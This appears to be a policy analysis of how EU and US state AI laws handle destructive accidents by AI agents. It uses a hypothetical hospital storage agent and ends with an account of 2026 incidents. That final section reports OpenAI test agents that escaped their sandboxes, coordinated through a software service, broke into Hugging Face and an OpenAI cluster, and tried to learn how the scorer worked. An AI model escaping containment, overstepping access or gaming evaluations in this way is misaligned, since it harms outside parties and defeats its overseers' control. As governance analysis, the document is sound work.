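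Developers can skip the outside evaluators if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences. This condition makes more sense for biological weapons, where a less knowledgeable model is usually less dangerous, than for accidents, since a model that scores lower at managing files may delete the wrong ones more often. Another condition partly corrects this by excluding models with known differences, including in their propensities, that could materially increase the risk.

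Next, the developer estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, in words or numbers, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer chooses the acceptable level itself but must do so in advance. As CSET points out, this stops the developer from adjusting its tolerance when a release is due.

For the four risks the code specifies, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. The developer may use different criteria for any other systemic risk if tiers are unsuitable.

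A developer may include a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, in a capability tier. For an unlisted risk, the developer could instead replace the tiers with a maximum failure rate. This option could be useful for accidents, where propensities matter more than abilities, although it looks like a concession to developers.

If any risk is unacceptable, listed or not, the developer must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It may proceed only once the risk is acceptable. The suggested safeguards include training the model to behave differently, releasing it in stages, and giving other companies tools to reduce the risk. Any of these could help with the storage agent. The code also expects safeguards to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks, but that matters less for the storage agent because its user only wants more disk space.

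The developer normally sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The report must explain why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and include test results, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe the process the developer used to identify systemic risks, but the code does not clearly require a reason for each risk the developer considered and rejected. The developer must also keep track of its key decisions, and the AI Office can ask for that information.

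### Three routes for the hospital's records

Suppose again that 2,000 hospitals use storage agents built on one model, and that the agents delete patient records once in 10,000 clean-ups, or about ten times a year. The developer is preparing a new version of the model and must decide what to do about the deletions.

A developer could treat the deletions as loss of control. It would not have to show that they were systemic, because loss of control is one of the four specified risks. But the deletions fit that heading poorly, since failures this rare hardly mean that people have lost control of the model.

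However, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), neither the code nor SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, defines loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight. The paper's own definition, for AI systems that companies use internally, includes a state in which people can no longer reliably reverse changes that AI makes. That could describe the deletion of a hospital's only copy of its records, which the hospital cannot reverse. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, treat loss of control as a matter of degree, which makes it easier to see the storage agent as a mild case.

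Even if the developer accepts a broad definition of loss of control, hospitals may not benefit much. The developer has to assess loss of control anyway, but its assessment could leave out patient records. It would also need a tier based on capabilities. For example, it could set the tier at the ability to manage a hospital's storage for a day without help, and require human approval for deletions by any model that reaches it. This would be a sensible safeguard, but a developer that thinks of loss of control mainly as escape is unlikely to think of it.

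Alternatively, the developer could put the deletions on its own list as a **major accident** and check whether they meet the three conditions. Ten separate losses a year would be terrible for the patients but would probably not have a significant impact on the EU market. A faulty update that made agents delete records at hundreds of hospitals on the same night might well have such an impact, and the fault would spread from one model through many products. The developer would also have to conclude that the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, which is defensible if hospitals hand over this work only because the model is so capable.

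The developer could then set a maximum of one wrong deletion a year, or about one in 100,000 clean-ups. To be 95% confident that the model meets this standard, the developer would need about 300,000 independent test runs without a wrong deletion. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n, and with p at one in 100,000, that chance falls to 5% after about 300,000 runs. The code also requires a safety margin, which makes sense here because real hospital servers will differ from the test servers.

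If the model deleted patient records in even one of the 300,000 runs, the developer could not claim this level of confidence. It could run more tests to find out whether the failure was a rare exception. If the model still missed the standard, the developer would have to reduce the risk, perhaps by training the model to ask before deleting unfamiliar files, and reassess it before release. An average failure rate is also a poor measure of the risk that a bad update affects many hospitals at once. To limit that risk, the developer could send each update to a few hospitals first and wait before sending it to the rest.

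The developer could also decide that the deletions are **not a systemic risk**, most plausibly because a much weaker model could make the same mistake. It would then not have to write scenarios about deletions, test for them or set an acceptable failure rate. Under the code, it could release the new version with the failure rate unchanged if the risks it did identify were acceptable.

This decision may be honest, but it saves the developer the cost of 300,000 tests, and no outsider has to approve it beforehand. However, under the code, signatories should interpret its appendix on risks in good faith when in doubt, and the AI Office can question the decision later.

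The table compares the duties of a signatory under the three routes.

| Step | Loss of control | Major accident | Not systemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that the risk is systemic | Automatic | The developer finds that all three conditions apply | The developer finds that at least one condition does not apply |
| Scenarios | Required for loss of control, but not necessarily about deletions | Required for the accident | None |
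| Tests | Internal and normally external tests of loss of control | Internal and normally external tests of the accident | None specifically for deletions |
| Likelihood and severity | The developer estimates both for loss of control | The developer estimates both for the accident | No estimate |
| Acceptable level | Capability tiers, to which the developer may add failure rates | Tiers or, if these are unsuitable, other criteria such as a failure rate | None |
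| Unacceptable result | Restrict or hold back the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess | The same | No automatic consequence |
| Model Report | Results and reasons for proceeding | Results and reasons for proceeding | Description of the identification process |
| Serious incidents | The developer must report them | The developer must report them | The developer must report them |

A later accident, such as one reported by a hospital, could also lead the developer to identify a risk that its original search missed. The developer has to consider serious incidents and near misses when it next identifies risks, and it has to update its Model Report if they materially undermine its reasons for considering the model safe enough.

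### How developers use their discretion

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, has published a template that companies can adapt, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It is written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer and draws mainly on the EU code. METR does not present the template as a recommendation and does not guarantee that it complies with the code.

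In the template, the developer always selects the four specified risks. It selects other risks using criteria similar to the code's, and takes poor reliability and lack of oversight into account. The November 2025 version adds a criterion from the Californian law, under which the developer considers whether the model's conduct would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This criterion does not cover the storage agent's conduct, because the agent did not steal anything or threaten anyone.

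The template's worked examples are about the four specified risks. A model reaches a cyber tier when it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. For loss of control, the August 2025 version has one tier for models that can do or greatly speed up AI research, and another for models that could sabotage critical work inside an AI company. METR reminds developers to cover any other risks they select, but the August version has no example of a tier for accidents. A developer could complete all the suggested tiers without testing whether its model deletes files it should keep.

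Some of METR's suggested safeguards would still have saved the patient records. The hypothetical developer in the template gives its AI agents only the permissions they need and requires human oversight of high-stakes decisions before it internally uses a model that has reached the sabotage tier. However, it introduces these safeguards because the model is capable of sabotage, not because the model makes mistakes.

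An earlier version of the template, which METR based on the third draft of the code, defined loss of control more broadly. It included models that "pursue unintended objectives in a way that causes large-scale harm", which could cover a serious accident even if people can still shut the model down. But its tiers also covered other dangers, including automated AI research and models that deceive the people monitoring them.

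Three of the largest developers have added safeguards against a listed risk without waiting for proof that their models had reached the threshold for it. METR noted in 2025 that Anthropic (Claude Opus 4), OpenAI (ChatGPT Agent) and Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) had each determined that their model might have reached a threshold for biological risk. This does not show whether any of the three tests for unintended destructive actions under its current framework, or would hold back a model that did badly. Any of them may run such tests as part of ordinary product development, because customers don't want to lose files. But a poor result in a product test does not trigger the code's rules on holding a model back unless the company treats the problem as part of a systemic risk.

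Other comparisons give little reason to expect developers to pay much attention to accidents. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that xAI's framework described safeguards for malicious use and loss of control, but only at a high level and without connecting them to the company's threshold. It found no public framework for some other companies. The 2026 paper on systems thinking found that most frameworks focus on loss of control caused by misalignment in the model itself, such as deception and scheming. Developers using such a framework could easily overlook an agent that deletes the wrong folder and says so.

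CSET cited a report which found that fewer than half of the companies reviewed had described substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. This finding is from 2025, before the Commission could enforce the rules, so practice may have improved. But companies that neglected the best-known dangers were probably not testing thoroughly for accidents either.

Outsiders may find it hard to check a company's tests for destructive mistakes. Under the code, developers publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive information. A company could therefore share its test results only with the AI Office.

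### Signatories and other developers

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to comply with Article 55 for any model with systemic risk. Companies may demonstrate compliance through other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

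A company that has not signed the code has not promised to assess the four specified risks. But it must still show that it has assessed and mitigated its systemic risks, and it would have trouble explaining why it ignored one of the four. Signatories and non-signatories are in a similar position on accidents, because either can argue that the risk is not systemic, though signatories have at least agreed to look for such risks in a structured way and to describe their search to the AI Office.

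The code's statement of objectives says that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The legal benefit of signing is therefore smaller than CSET suggested when it wrote that regulators would presume that a company following the code complies. If a signatory's model wiped hospital servers across Europe, the company could not conclusively show compliance by pointing to its assessment of the four specified risks.

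### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can now evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In extreme cases, it can have a model withdrawn or recalled (etailment, 2026, *EU-Kommission*). A company with inadequate safeguards risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

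When enforcement began, the Commission listed the large-scale harms that the most advanced providers must address. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the list consists of the four specified risks and threats to fundamental rights, so the Commission evidently thinks that a provider's duties extend beyond the four. It did not name accidents separately, though it referred to CBRN "incidents", which need not be attacks.

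The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

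The questions about monitoring could uncover accidents, because a developer that watches how people use its model may notice customers losing files. So far, however, the Commission has focused on much more dramatic incidents. In October, the Commission's vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had sent requests on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the requests concerned agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had gained access to outside organisations during tests. The AI Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient.

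On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen told journalists that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened and which of them had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Requests for information were the first step, she said, and a formal investigation could follow.

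The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models. This could matter for unlisted risks, because an AI Office with its own test servers could check for destructive mistakes even if the developer had decided not to. It may not have the capacity to check for much beyond the four specified risks. In October, the office had around 125 staff, and Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, considered this nowhere near enough, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

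Whether the Act covers harm that occurs during a model's testing is also disputed. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised this question about models that escape their test environments, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament argue that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development.

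The code supports a wider view, since signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. METR quotes Commission guidelines under which that lifecycle begins with the main training run. This argument is strong when a company later sells the model in the EU, but weaker for an experimental model that never reaches the market, because the Act's duties fall on companies as providers.

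The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, rejected the lawmakers' claim. He told reporters that the law applies from the testing phase if a provider experiences "a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market". He was using "loss of control" broadly, since his examples included biological and chemical misuse. But if the term is read narrowly, his condition would exclude a storage agent that destroyed a hospital's records during a trial while its developer could still have switched it off.

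## Duties that arise from harm, whatever its category

A defender of the EU's four-risk list can reply that accidents don't need to be on it. Other laws already require companies to report, prevent or pay for harm, and many of these laws apply whether or not anyone intended the harm. If they work well enough, leaving destructive agents off the list does little damage.

The easiest way to test the reply is to extend the hospital case. A week after the storage agent deletes the patient records, a man with a penicillin allergy arrives. Only the deleted file mentioned the allergy. A doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient spends several days in intensive care.

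### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, counts an AI system's malfunction, or any other incident involving it, as serious if it leads "directly or indirectly" to any of these outcomes:

- a death or serious damage to someone's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
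- serious harm to property or the environment.

The penicillin case meets the first condition. The definition does not depend on intent, and it covers harm caused indirectly, which matters here because a doctor, not the agent, prescribed the drug. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance counts conditions that require a hospital stay as serious harm to health.

Harm to one patient is also enough to trigger the reporting duty. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* compares Article 3(49) with Recital 110, whose systemic risks are much larger, on the scale of major accidents. The defender is therefore right that the duty covers many accidents far too small for the code's list of risks.

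The position is less clear if the hospital loses its records but no patient is harmed. If it cancels operations for three days and then reopens, the disruption is serious but probably not irreversible, even though the records are gone for good. Whether losing them is harm to property depends on whether data counts as property, which Article 3(49) doesn't specify. The outcome about fundamental rights seems more likely to apply, since EU data protection law requires hospitals to protect patient data against accidental loss. But a hospital that took reasonable precautions may have lost the data without breaking that law. DLA Piper reports that industry has broadly criticised many of the definition's terms as vague or undefined.

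Data protection law covers this loss more reliably. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the accidental destruction of personal data through a security failure is a breach, and the hospital normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. The notice concerns the hospital's handling of the data, so the authority may learn that a cleanup job went wrong without learning which AI model was responsible. The regulation also does not require the hospital to tell the model's developer.

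### Who reports, and how fast

Two duties in the AI Act use the definition of a serious incident. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report these incidents to national market surveillance authorities, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report them to the AI Office. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance covers only Article 73. Model providers can use the draft's explanation of serious harm as a guide, but it does not settle what they must report.

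The code of practice adds deadlines for its signatories. Each deadline depends on the harm and is counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Result of the model's involvement | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
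| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

In the penicillin case, the developer would have 15 days to report the harm, or 10 if the patient died. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, so the developer does not have to wait for proof. It updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report includes a root cause analysis with the inputs the model received and the outputs that led to the harm. For the storage agent, these would be the technician's instruction and the commands the agent ran, which the developer of another agent would most like to know.

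Cybersecurity breaches appear in this table although they are not among the outcomes in Article 3(49). Suppose the storage agent uses a password it found to enter another hospital's server, looks around and leaves without damaging anything. A company could argue that this is not a serious incident, and that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the Act's harms. The code's glossary supports this argument because it gives the Act's definitions priority. But the code lists a serious breach as a separate outcome, so a cautious developer would report the intrusion.

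### What incident reporting misses

A developer can report only the incidents it knows about. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users how to report problems. They also say that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the doctor's colleagues may see the penicillin case as an ordinary prescribing error. If nobody connects it with a storage job from the week before, the reporting deadline never starts to run.

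Developers have much weaker duties for near misses, which the code defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If a nurse notices the patient's allergy bracelet in time, the fault in the agent is the same, but the developer does not have to report it. The developer may have to reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that its model's systemic risks are unacceptable. The AI Office will probably learn of near misses only if a serious incident follows, because the report on that incident should mention connected patterns, such as data on near misses. The UK's 2023 guide for developers was better on this point because it suggested reporting near misses themselves.

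Small losses can also add up without anyone reporting them. If an agent deletes files at 50,000 businesses and each spends €500 replacing them, the total damage is €25 million, but probably no single loss is serious. The code lets a company cover several similar serious incidents in one report, but it has no rule for counting many minor incidents together as a serious one.

Incident reporting does help prevent repeat accidents. Signatories investigate the causes of an incident to improve their risk assessments. Under the code, an incident is resolved only once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate related systemic risks. If 2,000 hospitals use the agent and the developer corrects the fault after the first accident, the other 1,999 benefit. But the correction comes too late to prevent the accident at the first hospital, or at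 any of them if a bad update reaches all 2,000 on the same night.

### High-risk systems

Most of the AI Act's rules on preventing accidents apply only to high-risk systems. The provider of such a system must manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it suitably accurate and robust. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and tell the provider about serious incidents.

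These duties would suit the case of the storage agent well. The agent's provider would have to consider what happens if it misjudges a folder, and the hospital would need someone to watch the agent. That person might have asked it to list the folders before deleting them.

The storage agent is probably not a high-risk system, which weakens the defender's reply. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because the Act lists its use. The Act does not list tidying a server. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the listed fields include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. In healthcare, the list includes systems that decide who is eligible for public services and systems that sort emergency patients by urgency.

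The EU AI Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose. A program that ranks emergency patients is therefore high-risk even if a nurse checks every ranking. A storage agent with permission to erase the files behind those rankings is not high-risk, because its purpose is harmless, even though that permission makes it dangerous.

The EU has postponed the obligations even for systems that are clearly high-risk, through an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety law. Article 111(2)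 also generally exempts systems already on the market by those dates until their design changes significantly.

According to AKOS, the postponement covers the obligations for high-risk systems in general, so providers presumably do not have to report incidents under Article 73 until then either. Model developers' separate duty under Article 55 already applies, so for now the EU's incident reports on AI will come mainly from the companies that make the underlying models. These companies are often the furthest from the place where the harm occurs, such as a hospital.

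Article 73 will eventually add one way to catch a problem before it does damage, because it also covers a "widespread infringement". The European Commission's draft guidelines on the article, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), describe this as a breach of EU law that has harmed "or is likely to harm" the collective interests of individuals. But this applies only if someone breaks the law, and a system can be prone to accidents without any breach.

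### Product liability

Companies also try to prevent accidents because they may have to pay for them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs used over the internet. Under the directive, manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect.

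If the hospital buys a storage agent that the directive covers, the penicillin patient could claim compensation from the company that built the agent. If the fault came from the underlying model, the patient might also have a claim against the model's developer, as the maker of a defective component. Neither company could defend itself by arguing that accidents are not one of the EU code's four specified risks.

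The patient would still have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, which is difficult when a system's developers cannot fully explain its choices. The directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. In technically complex cases, courts can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would be hard to argue for deletions that a few thousand trial runs on a test server would have revealed.

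Liability therefore does more to prevent harm than incident reporting. A developer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to run those trials before release, even if it is sure that the risk is not systemic. But this incentive depends on injured people finding out what happened, and it is weaker for damage that would exceed what the company could pay.

The hospital also cannot claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. The directive excludes the destruction of data used for professional purposes, so the loss in the original case, a folder of patient records, is not covered unless someone is injured as a result. The hospital would have to rely on its contract with the supplier, which may limit the supplier's liability, or on national negligence law.

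In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with claims of that kind, where the claimant has to prove fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have been less useful for the storage agent than for a high-risk system, but the presumption could still have helped the hospital. Claimants now depend on each member state's ordinary rules.

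### Catastrophic risk in three American states

California's SB 53 was the first American state law on frontier AI safety. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that it would take effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's current threshold, and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

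The laws concentrate on catastrophic risk. Under the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
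- act without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack or, if a human had done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York first passed a different definition but has since adopted California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* treats the Illinois definition as consistent with the other two. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists fraud among the crimes in the Illinois law, but fraud does not appear in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed version of the bill, which predates the governor's signature. Including fraud would not change the result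 in the hospital case.

The table compares the laws, using the engrossed version for details of the Illinois law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Size of catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same |
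| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred | 72 hours from having reason to believe that it occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious physical injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

### Careless destruction

Suppose a faulty update makes storage agents delete patient records at 2,000 American hospitals, and each hospital loses $1 million. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold. SB 53 counts intangible property, so the total could also include the value of the data. It could not include a fall in the hospitals' share prices, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill.

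The accident is therefore big enough, but it fits none of the listed categories. The agents did not help anyone make a weapon, and they did not evade anyone's control. The clause on unsupervised conduct doesn't apply either, because deleting files with permission is not murder, assault, extortion or theft. Even a person who destroyed the records out of spite might be guilty only of vandalism or a computer crime, and neither is among the crimes the clause names.

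The remaining possibility is that the deletions are a cyberattack, a term missing from SB 53's list of definitions. An attack usually involves unauthorised access or an intention to do damage, and the storage agents had neither. Someone could still argue that wiping the records of 2,000 hospitals should count as a cyberattack because it has the same effects. That argument would be much stronger if the agents had used passwords they found to reach servers they were not supposed to touch.

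SB 53 leaves out careless destruction unless it is also a cyberattack or happens while a model is evading control. It also leaves out much careless killing, because negligent killing is normally manslaughter rather than murder. Its weapons clause is narrower than the EU code's definition of CBRN risk, which mentions accidents. An AI agent that sent a radioactive source to a scrapyard by mistake would probably be covered by the EU code but not by SB 53.

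In a finding at the start of SB 53, the legislature warns of catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". The finding's examples are AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and only the last is a malfunction. Surprisingly, the definition that creates the legal duties does not mention malfunctions.

Dropping the list of crimes would add only accidents as large as the catastrophes that the law already covers, because the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion exclude ordinary failures. A state that regulates a few companies may sensibly want a short law that concentrates on extreme events and leaves ordinary failures to the courts, and the law would still do that without the list.

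### Which incidents the states hear about

Frontier developers in California must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The second is unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, and the third is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same four kinds.

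The penicillin patient's injury could qualify only as loss of control, a category in which one injury is enough. None of the laws' definitions explains the term, but the hospital's technician could have stopped the agent at any time, so on the usual meaning the injury would not have to be reported in California. The same injury would have to be reported within 15 days in the EU, because the EU definition is based on the harm to the patient, while the state definitions also depend on the kind of behaviour that caused it.

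Deception is the only one of the four that requires no actual harm, but it would not cover the storage agent, which openly reported what it had done. All three laws also let members of the public report incidents, so the hospital could contact the authorities itself, but it would have to explain why the deletion qualifies.

A reporting duty that does not require harm may still leave out accidents. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the federal FRONTIER bill, notes that three of the bill's four reporting triggers do not depend on harm: unauthorised access to model weights, deception of the developer and loss of control. An agent that deletes the wrong folder under supervision would trigger none of these, however often it happened.

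### The broader texts that California and New York gave up

Both states could have defined the risk more broadly. New York's original bill, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It covered a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same three states of mind.

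Recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. Under New York's penal law, someone who recklessly damages another person's property can be guilty of criminal mischief if the damage exceeds $250. So the original bill could have covered some careless destruction. Asking what an AI agent knew would be odd, but its log might provide evidence. If the storage agent's log contained a note that the folder might hold patient records, and the agent deleted it anyway, the comparison with a reckless employee would be fairly close. The comparison would be weaker if the agent never considered what the folder contained. The developer could also point out that the agent had permission to delete files, since criminal mischief requires that the person had no right to do the damage and no reasonable ground to believe they had one.

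The original bill was also better at catching accidents before they became catastrophes. Developers would have had to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" within 72 hours if the incident was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* had a similar provision. Nobody asked the storage agent to delete patient records, so a single deletion might have been reportable if it revealed a fault that could affect thousands of hospitals.

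The New York bill's most important provision for prevention prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), replaced that section with transparency requirements like California's. The change benefits developers by making the rules nearly identical in both states. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the shorter reporting deadline is among the remaining differences. Accidents may have been removed as a by-product of this alignment, since the amending bill's stated findings do not discuss them.

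### What the state laws require before harm occurs

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. METR's *Frontier AI Regulations* says that the commitments in a framework are legally binding under SB 53, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer could voluntarily include a limit on destructive mistakes, but leaving it out is legally safer, because the developer might otherwise be fined for exceeding a limit that its competitors never set.

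Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model, stating the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. This duty is not limited to catastrophic risks, so the report could warn customers about deletions. The law requires developers to state any restrictions they have, but not to adopt suitable ones.

The definitions may change. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but its instructions concern which models and developers the law covers, not which harms. The offices in New York and Illinois can use their annual reports to recommend changes to any part of the law. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. Either office could propose bringing back recklessness or removing the list of crimes.

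The table shows how each rule applies to accidents caused by AI agents. "Before harm" means someone has a duty to reduce the risk in advance.

| Rule | Before harm | After harm | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code's risk process | If the developer identifies the accident as a systemic risk | The developer considers past incidents when it reassesses risks | Accidents that the developer finds not to be systemic |
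| Incident reporting by model developers in the EU | No | Report within 2 to 15 days under the code | Near misses on their own; minor losses |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Report to national authorities, presumably from the same dates | The storage agent and other systems outside the high-risk categories |
| EU data protection law | The hospital must secure patient data | The hospital normally notifies the authority within 72 hours | Accidents that do not involve personal data |
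| Revised Product Liability Directive | No direct duty, but a reason to test | Compensation for injured people | The hospital's own loss of records |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Frameworks for catastrophic risks; published restrictions on use | Report within 15 days or 72 hours if it is a critical safety incident | Careless destruction with permission, whatever its size |

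## Four incidents of 2026 set against the lists

In four incidents between April and July 2026, AI agents entered, or tried to enter, other people's computer systems while working on tasks that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had set. None of the three organisations wanted the agents to get into real outsiders' systems, so none of the incidents is misuse. It is harder to say which are accidents and which are loss of control.

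### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran several models through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Each agent had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text, known as a flag, to prove it had done so. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and OpenAI had not given them general internet access or a way to contact each other.

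According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions through a service that supplied them with software. They used it as a message board and as a route to the internet. Some then broke into Hugging Face, using previously unknown security flaws and login details they had found online. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack.

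Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the paper describing the test and expected the automatic scorer to also check how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

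The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company. MyJoyOnline reported that they used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI was affected too. The agents' heavy use of the software service had already caused an outage in early July, and by 19 July agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said that its customers' data was unaffected.

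Hugging Face's staff gave some support to calling this an accident. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also described the models as trying to solve the test, and it does not report that any agent resisted when it began stopping the runs on 19 July. OpenAI already monitored many of its models' training runs, but not these tests. It later found that the monitoring system it was using by late August, which it had improved with hindsight, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. On this view, people could have controlled the agents but supervised them badly.

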